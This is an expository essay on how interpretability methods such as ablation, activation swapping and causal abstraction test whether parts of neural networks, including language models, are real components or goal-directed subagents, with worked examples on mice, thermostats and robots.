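If the researchers had removed only A, the larger drop on X could have meant that any damage affects X more than Y. Removing B rules this out, because it harms Y and leaves X almost intact. Removing random parts of the same size as A shows how much damage to expect from losing that many units. Removing a random part lowers the score on each task by 30 points, whereas removing A lowers it by 60 points on X and only 4 on Y. A therefore matters more to X than a part of its size usually does, and less to Y. The researchers should try many random parts, since a single one might happen to contain few important units.

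This is good evidence that the line between A and B corresponds to something in the network, but it doesn't show that A performs task X. Pulling one fuse in a kitchen may stop the oven but not the fridge, and pulling another may do the reverse, though neither fuse heats or cools anything. The scores also don't show how A contributes, whether all of A is necessary, whether other units could do the same job, or whether A has any goals.

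The meaning of the 30% score depends on how well guessing would do. If each question in task X has four possible answers, guessing would give 25%, so removing A has destroyed nearly all of the ability. If each question has only two possible answers, guessing would give 50%. A score of 30% would then mean that the network systematically gives the wrong answer, which it could do only if it still had some of the information needed for the right one.

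Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a real case that resembles the fuse. The small language model Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the right capital city from two options. Yavuz selected twelve units (often called neurons) and set their activations to zero. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random units had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same selected units reduced the preference by 24%.

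When Yavuz replaced the twelve activations with their values from other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically about 2.5 in size and within about 0.12 of their average. The model needed this constant signal to answer well, but the experiment gave no evidence that the signal contained anything about Paris or Stockholm. Setting the activations to zero made them look like a part of the model that stores capital cities because zero was an abnormal value for these units. Researchers therefore often replace an activation with its average, or with its value from another input, so that the network still receives a normal value.

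### Steering and swapping

Steering strengthens a part instead of removing it. Researchers add the part's pattern to the model's activations as it runs and check whether the model produces more of the behaviour. If adding the Flatterer's pattern makes the model praise a terrible poem, the pattern can cause flattery, but the model may normally produce flattery in some other way.

An interchange intervention is more precise. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of the part they are studying. They then run the network on another input, the base, replacing that part's activations with the recorded ones and letting the rest of the network run as usual. Researchers have used steering and activation swapping to study personas in language models and a network that navigates mazes.

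A network that adds two-digit numbers might do so in three steps: add the ones digits, carry a 1 if the result is more than 9, and add the tens digits and the carry. Researchers who think that certain activations represent the carry can test this by running the network on 38 + 45, which has a carry of 1, and replacing those activations with the ones from 21 + 14, which has a carry of 0. The network should then get 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 for the tens digit and answer 73 instead of 83. If it answers 35, the researchers have transferred the whole sum, not just the carry. If it still answers 83, either the activations don't represent the carry or the network doesn't use them.

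Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed a general theory of such comparisons, which covers steering, swapping and many other methods. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two match. We can change the network, run it, and translate the resulting state into the terms of the simple model. Or we can translate the change first and then run the simple model. Both routes must lead to the same result. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), which builds on this theory, states the condition as an equation. In slightly different notation, it is:

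τ(Solve(N with I)) = Solve(A with ω(I))

N is the network, A is the simple model, and I is an intervention on the network. "Solve" gives the values of all the variables after a run. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the simple model, and ω translates the intervention. In the addition example, I puts the source's activations into the run on 38 + 45, and ω(I) sets the carry to 0. The left side is 73 if the network behaves as expected, and the right side is 73 by arithmetic. For exact abstraction, the equation must hold for every intervention under consideration.

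The equation alone doesn't locate the carry in the network. To locate it, we have to assign each variable of the simple model its own group of units. The groups can't overlap, but some units may belong to none.

Researchers usually can't test every intervention, so they test many pairs of inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines "interchange intervention accuracy" as the proportion of pairs on which the network's output matches the simple model's. This number can mislead. Suppose the base and the source have the same carry in half of the pairs. For those pairs, the swap shouldn't change the answer, and it won't even if the chosen activations have no effect on the output. Such activations would therefore score 50% in a network that adds correctly.

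Networks often spread information over many units, so researchers also use an "alignment map", which describes a layer's activations with a new set of numbers without losing any information. For example, we can describe the base's activations of 3 and 1 by their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. If the source has activations of 7 and 3, its sum is 10. Putting this sum into the base while keeping the base's difference gives activations of 6 and 4. This map is linear, so each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. "Distributed alignment search" trains the map, without changing the network, until swapping the new numbers has the effects that the simple model predicts.

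### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

Training the map makes the test more flexible, but it also gives the theorist a choice to make after seeing how the network behaves. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed how serious this is. They proved that if the map can take any form, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

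- There are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of finite texts.
- Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is big enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
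- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The proof covers interventions that use values taken from runs on other inputs. It works because the map can be a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so the map can assign to each setting of the activations the value the algorithm would compute for that input. After a swap, the map has to translate the new values back into activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, and by the third assumption such activations exist. The map therefore contains the algorithm, so the network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce the answers. This resembles Putnam's mapping for the rock, but the match also holds under interventions, which should have made it much harder to achieve.

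Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a program can learn such maps in practice. They trained a small network to report whether two pairs of inputs were alike, meaning that the inputs matched in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm first checks each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, this algorithm fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which seemed to show where the network did the checking. With a more flexible map, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the checking happened. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still achieved an accuracy of over 80%.

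They then tested Pythia, a family of language models for research, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order of the names in one internal variable and uses it to pick the answer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Flexible maps still matched the algorithm to smaller models that had failed to learn the task, and did so perfectly for models of every size with random weights. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 steps of training, but the most complex map fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began.

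The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, which the random networks don't do, so these experiments go further than the theorem. They suggest that the trained map was supplying the ability the researchers were looking for in the network. In practice, however, an algorithm that simply copies the first input scored only about 50% with every map, apparently because even the flexible map wasn't powerful enough.

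### Restricting the map and checking what it finds

One remedy suggested by the same experiments is to test the map on new kinds of input. The flexible maps did well on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the names were also new. A map that only works for familiar names has memorised them, and doesn't show how the model handles names in general.

Another approach is to fix the kind of map in advance and compare the trained network with a random one. The linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. This kind of match therefore depends on what the network has learned, whereas the flexible maps fitted equally well before and after training. Sutter and colleagues found this comparison suggestive, but admitted they couldn't justify preferring linear maps on principle. Some networks may represent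 information in more complicated ways, which a linear map would miss. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so they too may have supplied part of the ability.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Parasite Features* that restricting the map doesn't completely solve the problem. They considered a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". No competent model of English chooses the verb by gender, with "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman", but they asked whether a linear map could make this model appear to do so.

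A small example shows how the illusion arises. Suppose that one activation, g, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Nothing else in the network depends on g, so changing it alone doesn't affect the verb. Another activation, n, makes the verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. But a linear map could describe the activations by g and n − g instead of g and n. For "the man", these numbers are −1 and 0. If we replace g with its value for "the woman", 1, and keep n − g at 0, then n becomes 1 and the verb becomes plural. Gender then appears to control the verb, although it has no effect on the verb in the network's normal operation.

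A direction in a network is a weighted combination of activations. According to *Parasite Features*, if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough into two groups and another changes the output, some linear map will make the first appear to control the second. Under stricter conditions, this can happen even with rotations, which are linear maps that preserve all distances.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a false feature for gender in a Pythia model with about a billion weights. They found another in Llama 3.1-8B that would have misled a careful researcher. The model gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, and an existing benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that such models use a carry. Rotations had failed to find the carry, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions succeeded, and swapping the resulting feature changed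 the tens digit as expected.

Further checks gave evidence against the proposed carry. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten, whereas the directions found for grammatical agreement in number were not at right angles. Removing both arithmetic directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.12% on average. The small drop doesn't prove that the directions do nothing, because models can compensate for damage. But the same method could also make the "carry" appear to add or subtract numbers other than ten, which makes little sense if the model was using it to carry.

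A claim about a Flatterer therefore needs evidence from both swapping and removal. Swapping might show that certain activations can turn criticism into praise, but if the model flatters just as much with them removed, it probably doesn't normally rely on them to flatter.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even without a flexible map, more than one account may pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two inner layers of three units each, so they could examine far more possibilities than anyone could in a language model.

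Researchers searched a trained network in two ways. In one, they looked for subsets of the network's units and connections, called circuits, that gave the right answers on their own. They found 85, each with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of simple logical operations, or 45,543 in all. In the other, they proposed two algorithms and looked for places in the network where interventions matched each one. They found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

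These numbers may exaggerate the disagreement. For another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list the matches in detail. Their test ruled out all but four of 56 formulas for "exclusive or". Two of the four use the same units with opposite labels. In one formula, a certain unit computes whether both inputs are 1, and in the other, it computes whether they are not both 1. Each formula is easy to translate into the other, so they are hardly rival explanations. But each formula also matched the network in two places, because either of two units could represent "at least one input is 1", and these matches really do disagree about where the network computes this.

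The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the inner layers went from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm matched rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such place, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several operations at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four operations. This offers some hope for language models, which have to use the same units for many tasks.

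Preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation, but Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not always need a unique one. Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a network, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. This is less helpful to someone who claims that a network contains two particular parts, since a different division could be just as useful.

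Later work suggests the problem isn't confined to tiny networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found evidence of multiple explanations in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make in circuit analysis, and concluded that the evidence for a circuit doesn't hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. It also cites a study in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation. Two research groups that find different circuits may therefore agree about how the network works and disagree only about which units carry out the computation.

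Yavuz tested particular groups of units using questions that require two facts. One question requires going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz recorded the activations of twelve units while a model answered a simpler question, who the film's main character is, and put them into the run on the harder question. The model then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". Across three small models, such swaps changed which of the two answers the model preferred in 28 of 32 cases, while swapping random units never did. Inserting activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was probably just disruption.

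Twelve units have only 4,096 possible subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. For *The Lion King*, four units were enough to change the preferred answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff between lower and higher confidence after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence needs a new test.

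If a Flatterer's activations split in the same way, one researcher could report two small Flatterers and another could report a single Flatterer with more units than necessary. Swapping each subset separately would change the model's replies whichever researcher was right, so they couldn't use that test to decide between the two reports.

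## Testing whether the parts are agents

A car's brakes are a real part of the car with the job of stopping it, but nobody thinks they want it to stop. If the brake pedal failed, a passenger who wanted the car to stop would pull the handbrake or shout at the driver to change down. When we call something an agent, we expect it to try other ways of reaching its goal like this, including in situations nobody has tested. A component of a network could pass every removal and swapping test without meeting this expectation.

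### Whether a part can want anything

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think no experiment could show that a part of an animal believes or wants something. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that words like "believe" and "want" make sense only when we apply them to the whole animal, and they call applying them to its parts the "mereological fallacy". On this view, "her brain remembers the way home" is confused rather than false. Their reason, as Balderas Rosas (2014) explains in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, is that we ascribe beliefs based on what people say and do. A brain can't speak, point or look surprised, so nothing we could observe would count as its showing a belief.

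The objection only counts against parts that don't behave in the relevant ways, though these include neurons and most of what researchers find in a neural network. Bennett and Hacker follow Wittgenstein, who allowed that we can say a human being, or something that behaves like one, sees or is blind. The little man whom Sober's surgeons might find in a skull would behave like a human being, so he could have beliefs.

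Bennett and Hacker also reject Dennett's reply that the parts have partial, simpler versions of a person's states. They accept that people can extend a word by analogy, but object that the parts show no behaviour that would support ascribing even simpler versions of these states to them. Balderas Rosas defends Dennett by treating his psychological words as technical terms. On this reading, when Dennett says that a part of the brain "decides", he is only assigning it a job.

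If "wants" only names a job, Dennett isn't talking nonsense, but "this part wants polite replies" then means only that the part's job is to produce polite replies. That gives us no reason to expect the part to find another way to produce them if someone interferes. People who claim that a network contains a subagent usually do expect this, so they need more than Dennett's technical sense. They can say which of our ordinary expectations about agents the part will meet, and then check. This partly satisfies Bennett and Hacker too, since it replaces a loose use of a word with something to observe.

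Researchers can test whether a part is an agent in at least three ways. They can check whether assuming it has a goal predicts its behaviour better than a plain causal rule does, whether it reaches the same end by new means when someone blocks the old route, and whether it would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

### Predicting a part from its goal

We can take the intentional stance towards anything, including Searle's nail, so a useful test has to compare it with another way of describing the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by what it tries to maximise. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate from a system's behaviour how likely it is to be one or the other.

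Suppose a mouse has often turned left and found cheese. An experimenter now moves the cheese to a new place before each of four runs, and the mouse turns toward it every time. Each of these turns had a probability of 0.9 if the mouse wants the cheese, and 0.5 if it follows a rule that doesn't depend on where the cheese is. The four turns are therefore (0.9 / 0.5)⁴, or about 10.5, times as likely if the mouse wants the cheese. Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be 91% confident that it does.

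However, "turn towards the smell of cheese" is also a rule, and it predicts the four turns just as well as the goal does, so the result depends on which rules the researchers consider. The method has also had little practical testing. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) reports that Orseau and colleagues tested it only on small grids.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that compares the goal with chance instead. They build a model of an agent that pursues the goal with some degree of competence, and choose the degree that best fits the system's behaviour. The score is:

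score = average log-probability of the system's choices under this model − their log-probability under random choice

If a mouse with two options heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives its choices an average log-probability of −0.50. A model of random choice gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always headed for the cheese or always avoided it would get the maximum score, 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely it is that a system would do so well or so badly by accident.

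A mechanism can easily beat chance. A thermostat that always turns the heating on in a cold room gets the maximum score for keeping the room warm, though the rule "on below 20 degrees" already predicts everything it does. If we allow any goal, a system that always gives the same output for the same input also gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes would tell us little. The target has to be something downstream of the output that the output could affect but might not.

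Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour fits all of these goals. They conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. But goals that lead to the same behaviour in one situation often lead to different behaviour in another. If the experimenter replaces the cheese with bread, a mouse that wants to end its hunger will still run to it. Researchers can't rule out every rival goal by varying the situation, but they can find out whether a goal they stated beforehand is wrong.

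Rajcic and Søgaard raise another problem that matters more for subagents. They imagine two mice that can both smell the cheese and see each other move. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse thinks the second will do. The calculations soon become unmanageable, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure avoids them by treating everything around the agent as part of a passive environment. In a mind with several subagents, each would be surrounded by others that respond to it, so the measure would be least reliable when applied to a subagent.

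A part fails the prediction test if a plain causal rule predicts its behavior as well as a goal does in situations where the two could give different predictions. Comparing a short rule that makes some mistakes with a long one that makes none is a question about description length.

### Reaching the same end by another route

The idea that an agent changes its behaviour to reach the same end goes back to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. The idea is still common, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria, lists resilience and adaptation among the components of goal-directed behaviour. To test a part for this, researchers block its usual route to the supposed goal and leave another open, and the part fails if it does exactly what it did before.

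Some things pass the detour test without being agents. If you dam a stream, the water rises until it runs over the lowest point of the bank and continues downhill. It reaches the same end by a new route, but we can predict both routes equally well from gravity and the shape of the ground. Passing the test is therefore much weaker evidence of agency when the same simple rule covers both routes.

In a network, researchers also have to find out what produced the detour. If they remove one group of units and the behaviour returns, other units may have compensated for the damage, and the removed group can't have produced the recovery. To test that group, they should instead leave it in place and block its path to the goal.

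A part can also fail the test and still be an agent. A prisoner in a locked cell may sit motionless all day and still want to get out. So failure is evidence that a part isn't an agent only if the part could have used another route.

### Changing what a part's actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions had different effects. This distinguishes doing something for a reason from doing it by accident. In their example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water as well as a valve would, but the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if its customers began to care more about price. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues, who consider only what a system actually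 does, could mistake the rock for an agent.

The definition uses a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. Each variable, such as a mouse's choice of direction, is paired with a "mechanism", the rule that determines its value. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first rule changes the second.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and on the other side with a probability of 0.25. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. The chance of getting it by stepping right is:

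0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Stepping left gives the mouse only a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start to step left once it has had many trials to learn this. The graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mechanism for the mouse's choice. It also has an arrow from the mechanism for the ice to the mechanism for the choice, because if the cheese were usually on the right but the ice usually carried the mouse the wrong way, the mouse would do better to step left.

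Further changes to the setup distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it will stop adapting altogether. Something that still changed its choices at that point would not be changing them for their effects.

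Suppose a heating system has a setting A that warms the room by one degree and a setting B that cools it by one degree. A simple thermostat chooses A whenever the room is below 20 degrees. If someone swaps the wires so that A cools the room and B warms it, the thermostat still chooses A in a cold room, and the room gets colder. There is no arrow from the heater's mechanism to the thermostat's, so the thermostat isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater worked this way. So by their definition, the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

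A controller that learns could replace the thermostat. It estimates how far from 20 degrees each setting will leave the room, usually picks the setting with the lower estimate, and occasionally tries the other. In a room that starts each trial at 17 degrees, A leads to 18 and B to 16, so the estimates settle at 2 for A and 4 for B. After someone swaps the wires, A leads to 16 and B to 18. If each trial moves an estimate halfway to the actual distance, two trials of A raise its estimate from 2 to 3 and then to 3.5. Two trials of B lower its estimate from 4 to 3 and then to 2.5. The controller now usually picks B, and the room gets warmer again. Here the graph does have the arrow, so the controller is an agent by this definition even though it only does simple arithmetic.

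The controller would fail as the thermostat does if its estimates could no longer change. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most networks trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The training process counts as an agent, but the trained network generally doesn't, because its weights no longer change. This threatens most claims about subagents in deployed language models. But a model with fixed weights can still respond to what came earlier in a conversation, so if we treat a long conversation as a series of trials, a part of the model could adapt during it. The part fails if the conversation has made clear that its effects have changed and it still behaves as before.

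The number of agents the method finds depends on the variables that researchers choose. In one common design, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" takes the action with the best estimate. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in this system. The critic adapts when the world begins to reward different actions, because it aims for accurate estimates, while the actor adapts only when the critic's estimates change. With fewer variables, the same system appears as a single agent that tries to influence the world and the reward, a description they accept as accurate but less detailed. The method can also merge agents that are obviously separate. When a human and a robot share a goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, so it would also miss a second subagent with the same goal as the first.

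### A component that makes replies polite

Suppose researchers find a group of 40 units, C, in a language model. The model answers 90% of complaints politely, but only 60% if they remove C. Its answers are as accurate as before, and removing other groups of 40 units hardly affects how polite the answers are. C is therefore a real part of the model that contributes to politeness. Suppose someone then claims that C is a Diplomat, a subagent that wants the replies to be polite.

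A plain rule might say that C becomes active whenever the message is a complaint and multiplies the odds of a polite reply by six, which would raise a probability of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) to 90% (9 to 1). To compare this rule with the goal, the researchers add an instruction to be polite, so that nearly every reply would be polite even without C. Under the rule, C should be as active as ever, while a Diplomat could stay inactive because the instruction is enough. If C is as active as ever, a defender could say that a Diplomat loses nothing by helping anyway, but then the two accounts predict the same thing and the goal adds nothing to the rule. MacDermott and colleagues' measure wouldn't reveal that the goal is redundant. If C's choice is whether to be active, and its target is a polite reply, C always makes the better choice when a user complains, so it gets the maximum score of 0.69.

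To block C's usual route, the researchers need to know what it is. Suppose C works by making words such as "thanks" and "sorry" more likely. The researchers prevent the model from writing these words and check whether C begins to promote other courtesies. They can't judge this from the replies alone, because other courtesies can become more common even if C does nothing new. If a reply would have started with "Thanks" 60% of the time, "Happy" (as in "Happy to help") 20% and "What" 20%, forbidding "Thanks" raises "Happy" to 50% because the remaining probabilities have to add up to one. The researchers therefore have to look at C's own activations. If these still promote only the forbidden words, C fails the test.

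Finally, the researchers reverse the sign of the weights that lead out of C, so that its activity now makes polite replies less likely. They continue the conversation until the model has received several messages from a user upset by its rudeness. A Diplomat that could learn from these messages would become inactive. If C stays active and the replies stay rude, C fails this test too. More training might make the model polite again, either by reversing C or by having other units take over its function. But that adaptation would come from training, which adjusts the whole network, so it gives us no reason to single C out as an agent.

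If C fails all three tests, "Diplomat" is a misleading name for it. The name might lead people to expect C to work around attempts to suppress it, or to suspect that its politeness is a tactic, and the researchers found no evidence for either. They know only that C is a component that makes polite replies more likely. If C passes only one test, reporting which one is more useful than arguing about whether C is an agent, because each test supports a different expectation.

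### Several agents, or one agent in pieces

The parts of an agent don't have to be agents themselves. A delivery robot might have a stored destination, a map that it updates from its cameras, a program that finds routes, and a set of wheels. If a street is closed, the robot takes another, so the robot as a whole passes the detour test, but none of these parts is an agent. The stored destination supplies the goal, but it is just an address. The map records where the streets are and would be equally useful to a robot going somewhere else. The route finder plans a journey to any address it receives and has no goal of its own.

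Researchers can intervene on an agent to test whether it contains several agents with goals of their own or a single planner that works on whatever goal it receives. Suppose a household robot cooks and cleans. If it contains a Cook and a Cleaner that each do their own planning, damaging the Cleaner's planning should leave the cooking as good as before. If it has a single planner, damaging that planner should spoil both the cooking and the cleaning, while replacing the stored goal should make the robot pursue the new goal as skillfully as it pursued the old one.

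Some cases are mixed. A robot might have separate goals for cooking and cleaning but only one planner and one map. We could call this two subagents that share a planner and a map, or one agent with two goals. Both descriptions predict the same result if someone damages the planner or deletes a goal, so "subagent" adds very little here.

The evaluators and rememberers of Dennett's programmer are much more like the parts of the delivery robot than like a Cook and a Cleaner. A rememberer stores things and returns them on request, whatever the request is for. An evaluator comes closest to having a goal, because it rates some results above others, but it does nothing to bring about the results it rates higher. Dennett's later picture of neurons that compete for supplies is a better example of a division into agents.

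Even if Dennett's procedure succeeded completely for some mind, it wouldn't show that the mind was several agents. Someone who finds an evaluator in a network has found at most part of an agent. It also makes no sense to ask whether a memory and a planner have made a bargain or which is winning. The members of Wentworth's committees can make deals and veto each other's choices only because each member prefers some outcomes to others. Anyone who explains a model's behaviour by a conflict between its parts therefore has to show that the parts have goals, which is harder than showing that they perform functions.

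### Kulveit's hierarchy of agents

In a conversation with the language model Claude in *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit (2024) argues that agents made of agents are common and important. We can often predict the behavior of both a company and its departments, or a state and its citizens, by ascribing goals to them. Kulveit calls the larger agent a "superagent" and its members "subagents". Using the intentional stance, he counts both levels as agents if it is useful to treat both that way.

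Kulveit wants a mathematical theory of such systems that would do for them what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. He wants it to use the same kind of mathematical object at every level, so a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract wouldn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. It should also describe conflicts between levels, as when a superagent gains agency at its members' expense. He hopes it could even define what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents, since he believes some people, like dictators, suppress parts of themselves, while others get their desires to cooperate.

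He also applies the idea to AI systems. During training, a model may learn to track several objectives, such as being helpful and being harmless, and we could think of it as composed of smaller AIs that each track one. If such a model helped prepare the data for its own further training, how these parts interacted would influence what it came to value.

One commenter objected that a single human mind is "modeled very poorly as a composite of multiple agents", and that the idea is much more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter agreed that people can describe a mind this way, but thought the description was of little use. The commenter expected the first artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly human abilities across the board) to have components with different abilities and tendencies, but didn't expect those components to behave much like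 agents.

In the same exchange, Kulveit said he expected the first AGI to be a composite, much as a human mind is. He also said a superagent need not be more powerful than its subagents. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, has some agency, but much less than its members. He argued that developers need mathematics to specify how a system's values should change. An instruction in ordinary words, such as "become less surprised by what you read", depends on how the model understands "surprised", and heavy training could distort that understanding. He thought a mathematical objective would hold up better as systems became more intelligent.

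These are good reasons to want a theory of agents made of agents, but they don't show that a mind or a language model is made of agents. A company clearly is, since its purchasing department will look for another supplier if the usual one goes bankrupt and will change how it buys if its budget rules change. Kulveit reports no comparable finding about the parts of a model that track helpfulness and harmlessness. They could just be two evaluators that rate possible replies for a single agent. The commenter offered no experiments either, and the claim about neuroscientists is only an impression. But both sides accept that the description has to be useful, so it is up to Kulveit to give a case in which treating the parts of one mind as agents predicts something that treating them as evaluators doesn't.

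Even a successful theory of this kind would only describe how agents combine. To explain how anything can be an agent, we would have to divide the smallest subagents into parts that have no goals, as we did with the delivery robot.

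## Choosing between rival descriptions of the same system

Even if a proposed pair of subagents passes the removal and detour tests, a different pair, a single agent, or a mechanism with no goals might explain the same results. Each account will probably get some cases wrong, and its supporters can always correct a mistake by adding a clause. To compare the accounts, we therefore have to weigh their mistakes against their length.

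### Patterns that shorten a message

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) developed a way to choose between rival descriptions while defending the reality of beliefs. He printed six pictures, each made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Every row alternated between ten black dots and ten white ones, forming five black bars, and a program then added random noise, more to some pictures than to others. You could send someone one of these pictures by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, one to record whether each dot is black or white. Or you could describe the bars and then list the dots that don't fit. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

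The cost of the exceptions depends on how common they are. If a fraction p of n dots don't fit, a good code can list them in about n × H(p) bits, where H is the "binary entropy":

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H rises from 0 when there are no exceptions to 1 when half the dots are exceptions. When a quarter of the dots are exceptions, listing them takes 900 × 0.81, or about 730 bits, so the bars are a real pattern if we can describe them in fewer than 170 bits. When half the dots are exceptions, listing them takes 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing. This is the case in Dennett's noisiest picture, where the program printed bars but the noise destroyed the pattern.

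Dennett thinks that beliefs and goals are patterns of this kind in what people do. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A single rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. With trillions of cells, someone could build a computer that plays chess against itself. Anyone who applied the rule to every cell would predict the chess game without error, but only after an enormous amount of arithmetic. Someone who assumed that the computer was trying to win could look for a good move instead, and would usually be right. Much of the saving is in calculation, which description length doesn't measure, so the shortest description isn't always the most useful.

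### A robot at a fork

An invented example shows how the comparison works. A trained network steers a small robot to a fork 1,000 times, and someone records whether it turns left or right. One branch always leads to a charger with a blue light above it, and on some runs one branch is noisy. Everyone knows where the charger, the light and the noise were on each run, so a message has to convey only the turns. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. There are three proposed accounts:

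- **One goal:** the robot wants to recharge.
- **Two subagents:** one wants to recharge and the other wants quiet, and the second wins whenever a branch is noisy.
- **A plain rule:** turn away from noise, and if there is none, turn towards the blue light.

| Account | Bits to state it | Wrong turns | Bits for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 50 | 200 | 722 | 772 |
| Two subagents | 90 | 50 | 286 | 376 |
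| Plain rule | 60 | 50 | 286 | 346 |

All three descriptions capture real patterns by Dennett's standard, because each takes fewer than 1,000 bits. The subagent description takes 40 more bits to state than the single goal but saves 436 bits on exceptions. However, the plain rule makes as many mistakes as the subagent description and is 30 bits shorter. If it also makes them on the same runs, the two descriptions predict the same turns, and nothing in the record justifies the extra 30 bits used to describe what the subagents want.

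The single-goal description is also a weak comparison. One agent could want both to recharge and to avoid noise, and care more about avoiding noise. This description would predict the same turns as the two-subagent description and might well be shorter, since it doesn't have to divide the robot in two. The two-subagent description is much shorter than the single-goal one, but this is only evidence that two considerations guide the robot, not that it contains two agents.

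### New conditions and a different language

The plain rule could lose its lead if conditions changed. Suppose someone moves the blue light to the other branch for 200 quiet runs, leaving the charger in plain view, and the robot goes to the charger on 190 of them. Under the rule, it would have followed the light. Over all 1,200 runs, the rule is wrong 240 times and takes about 926 bits in total, while the subagent description is wrong 60 times and takes about 434.

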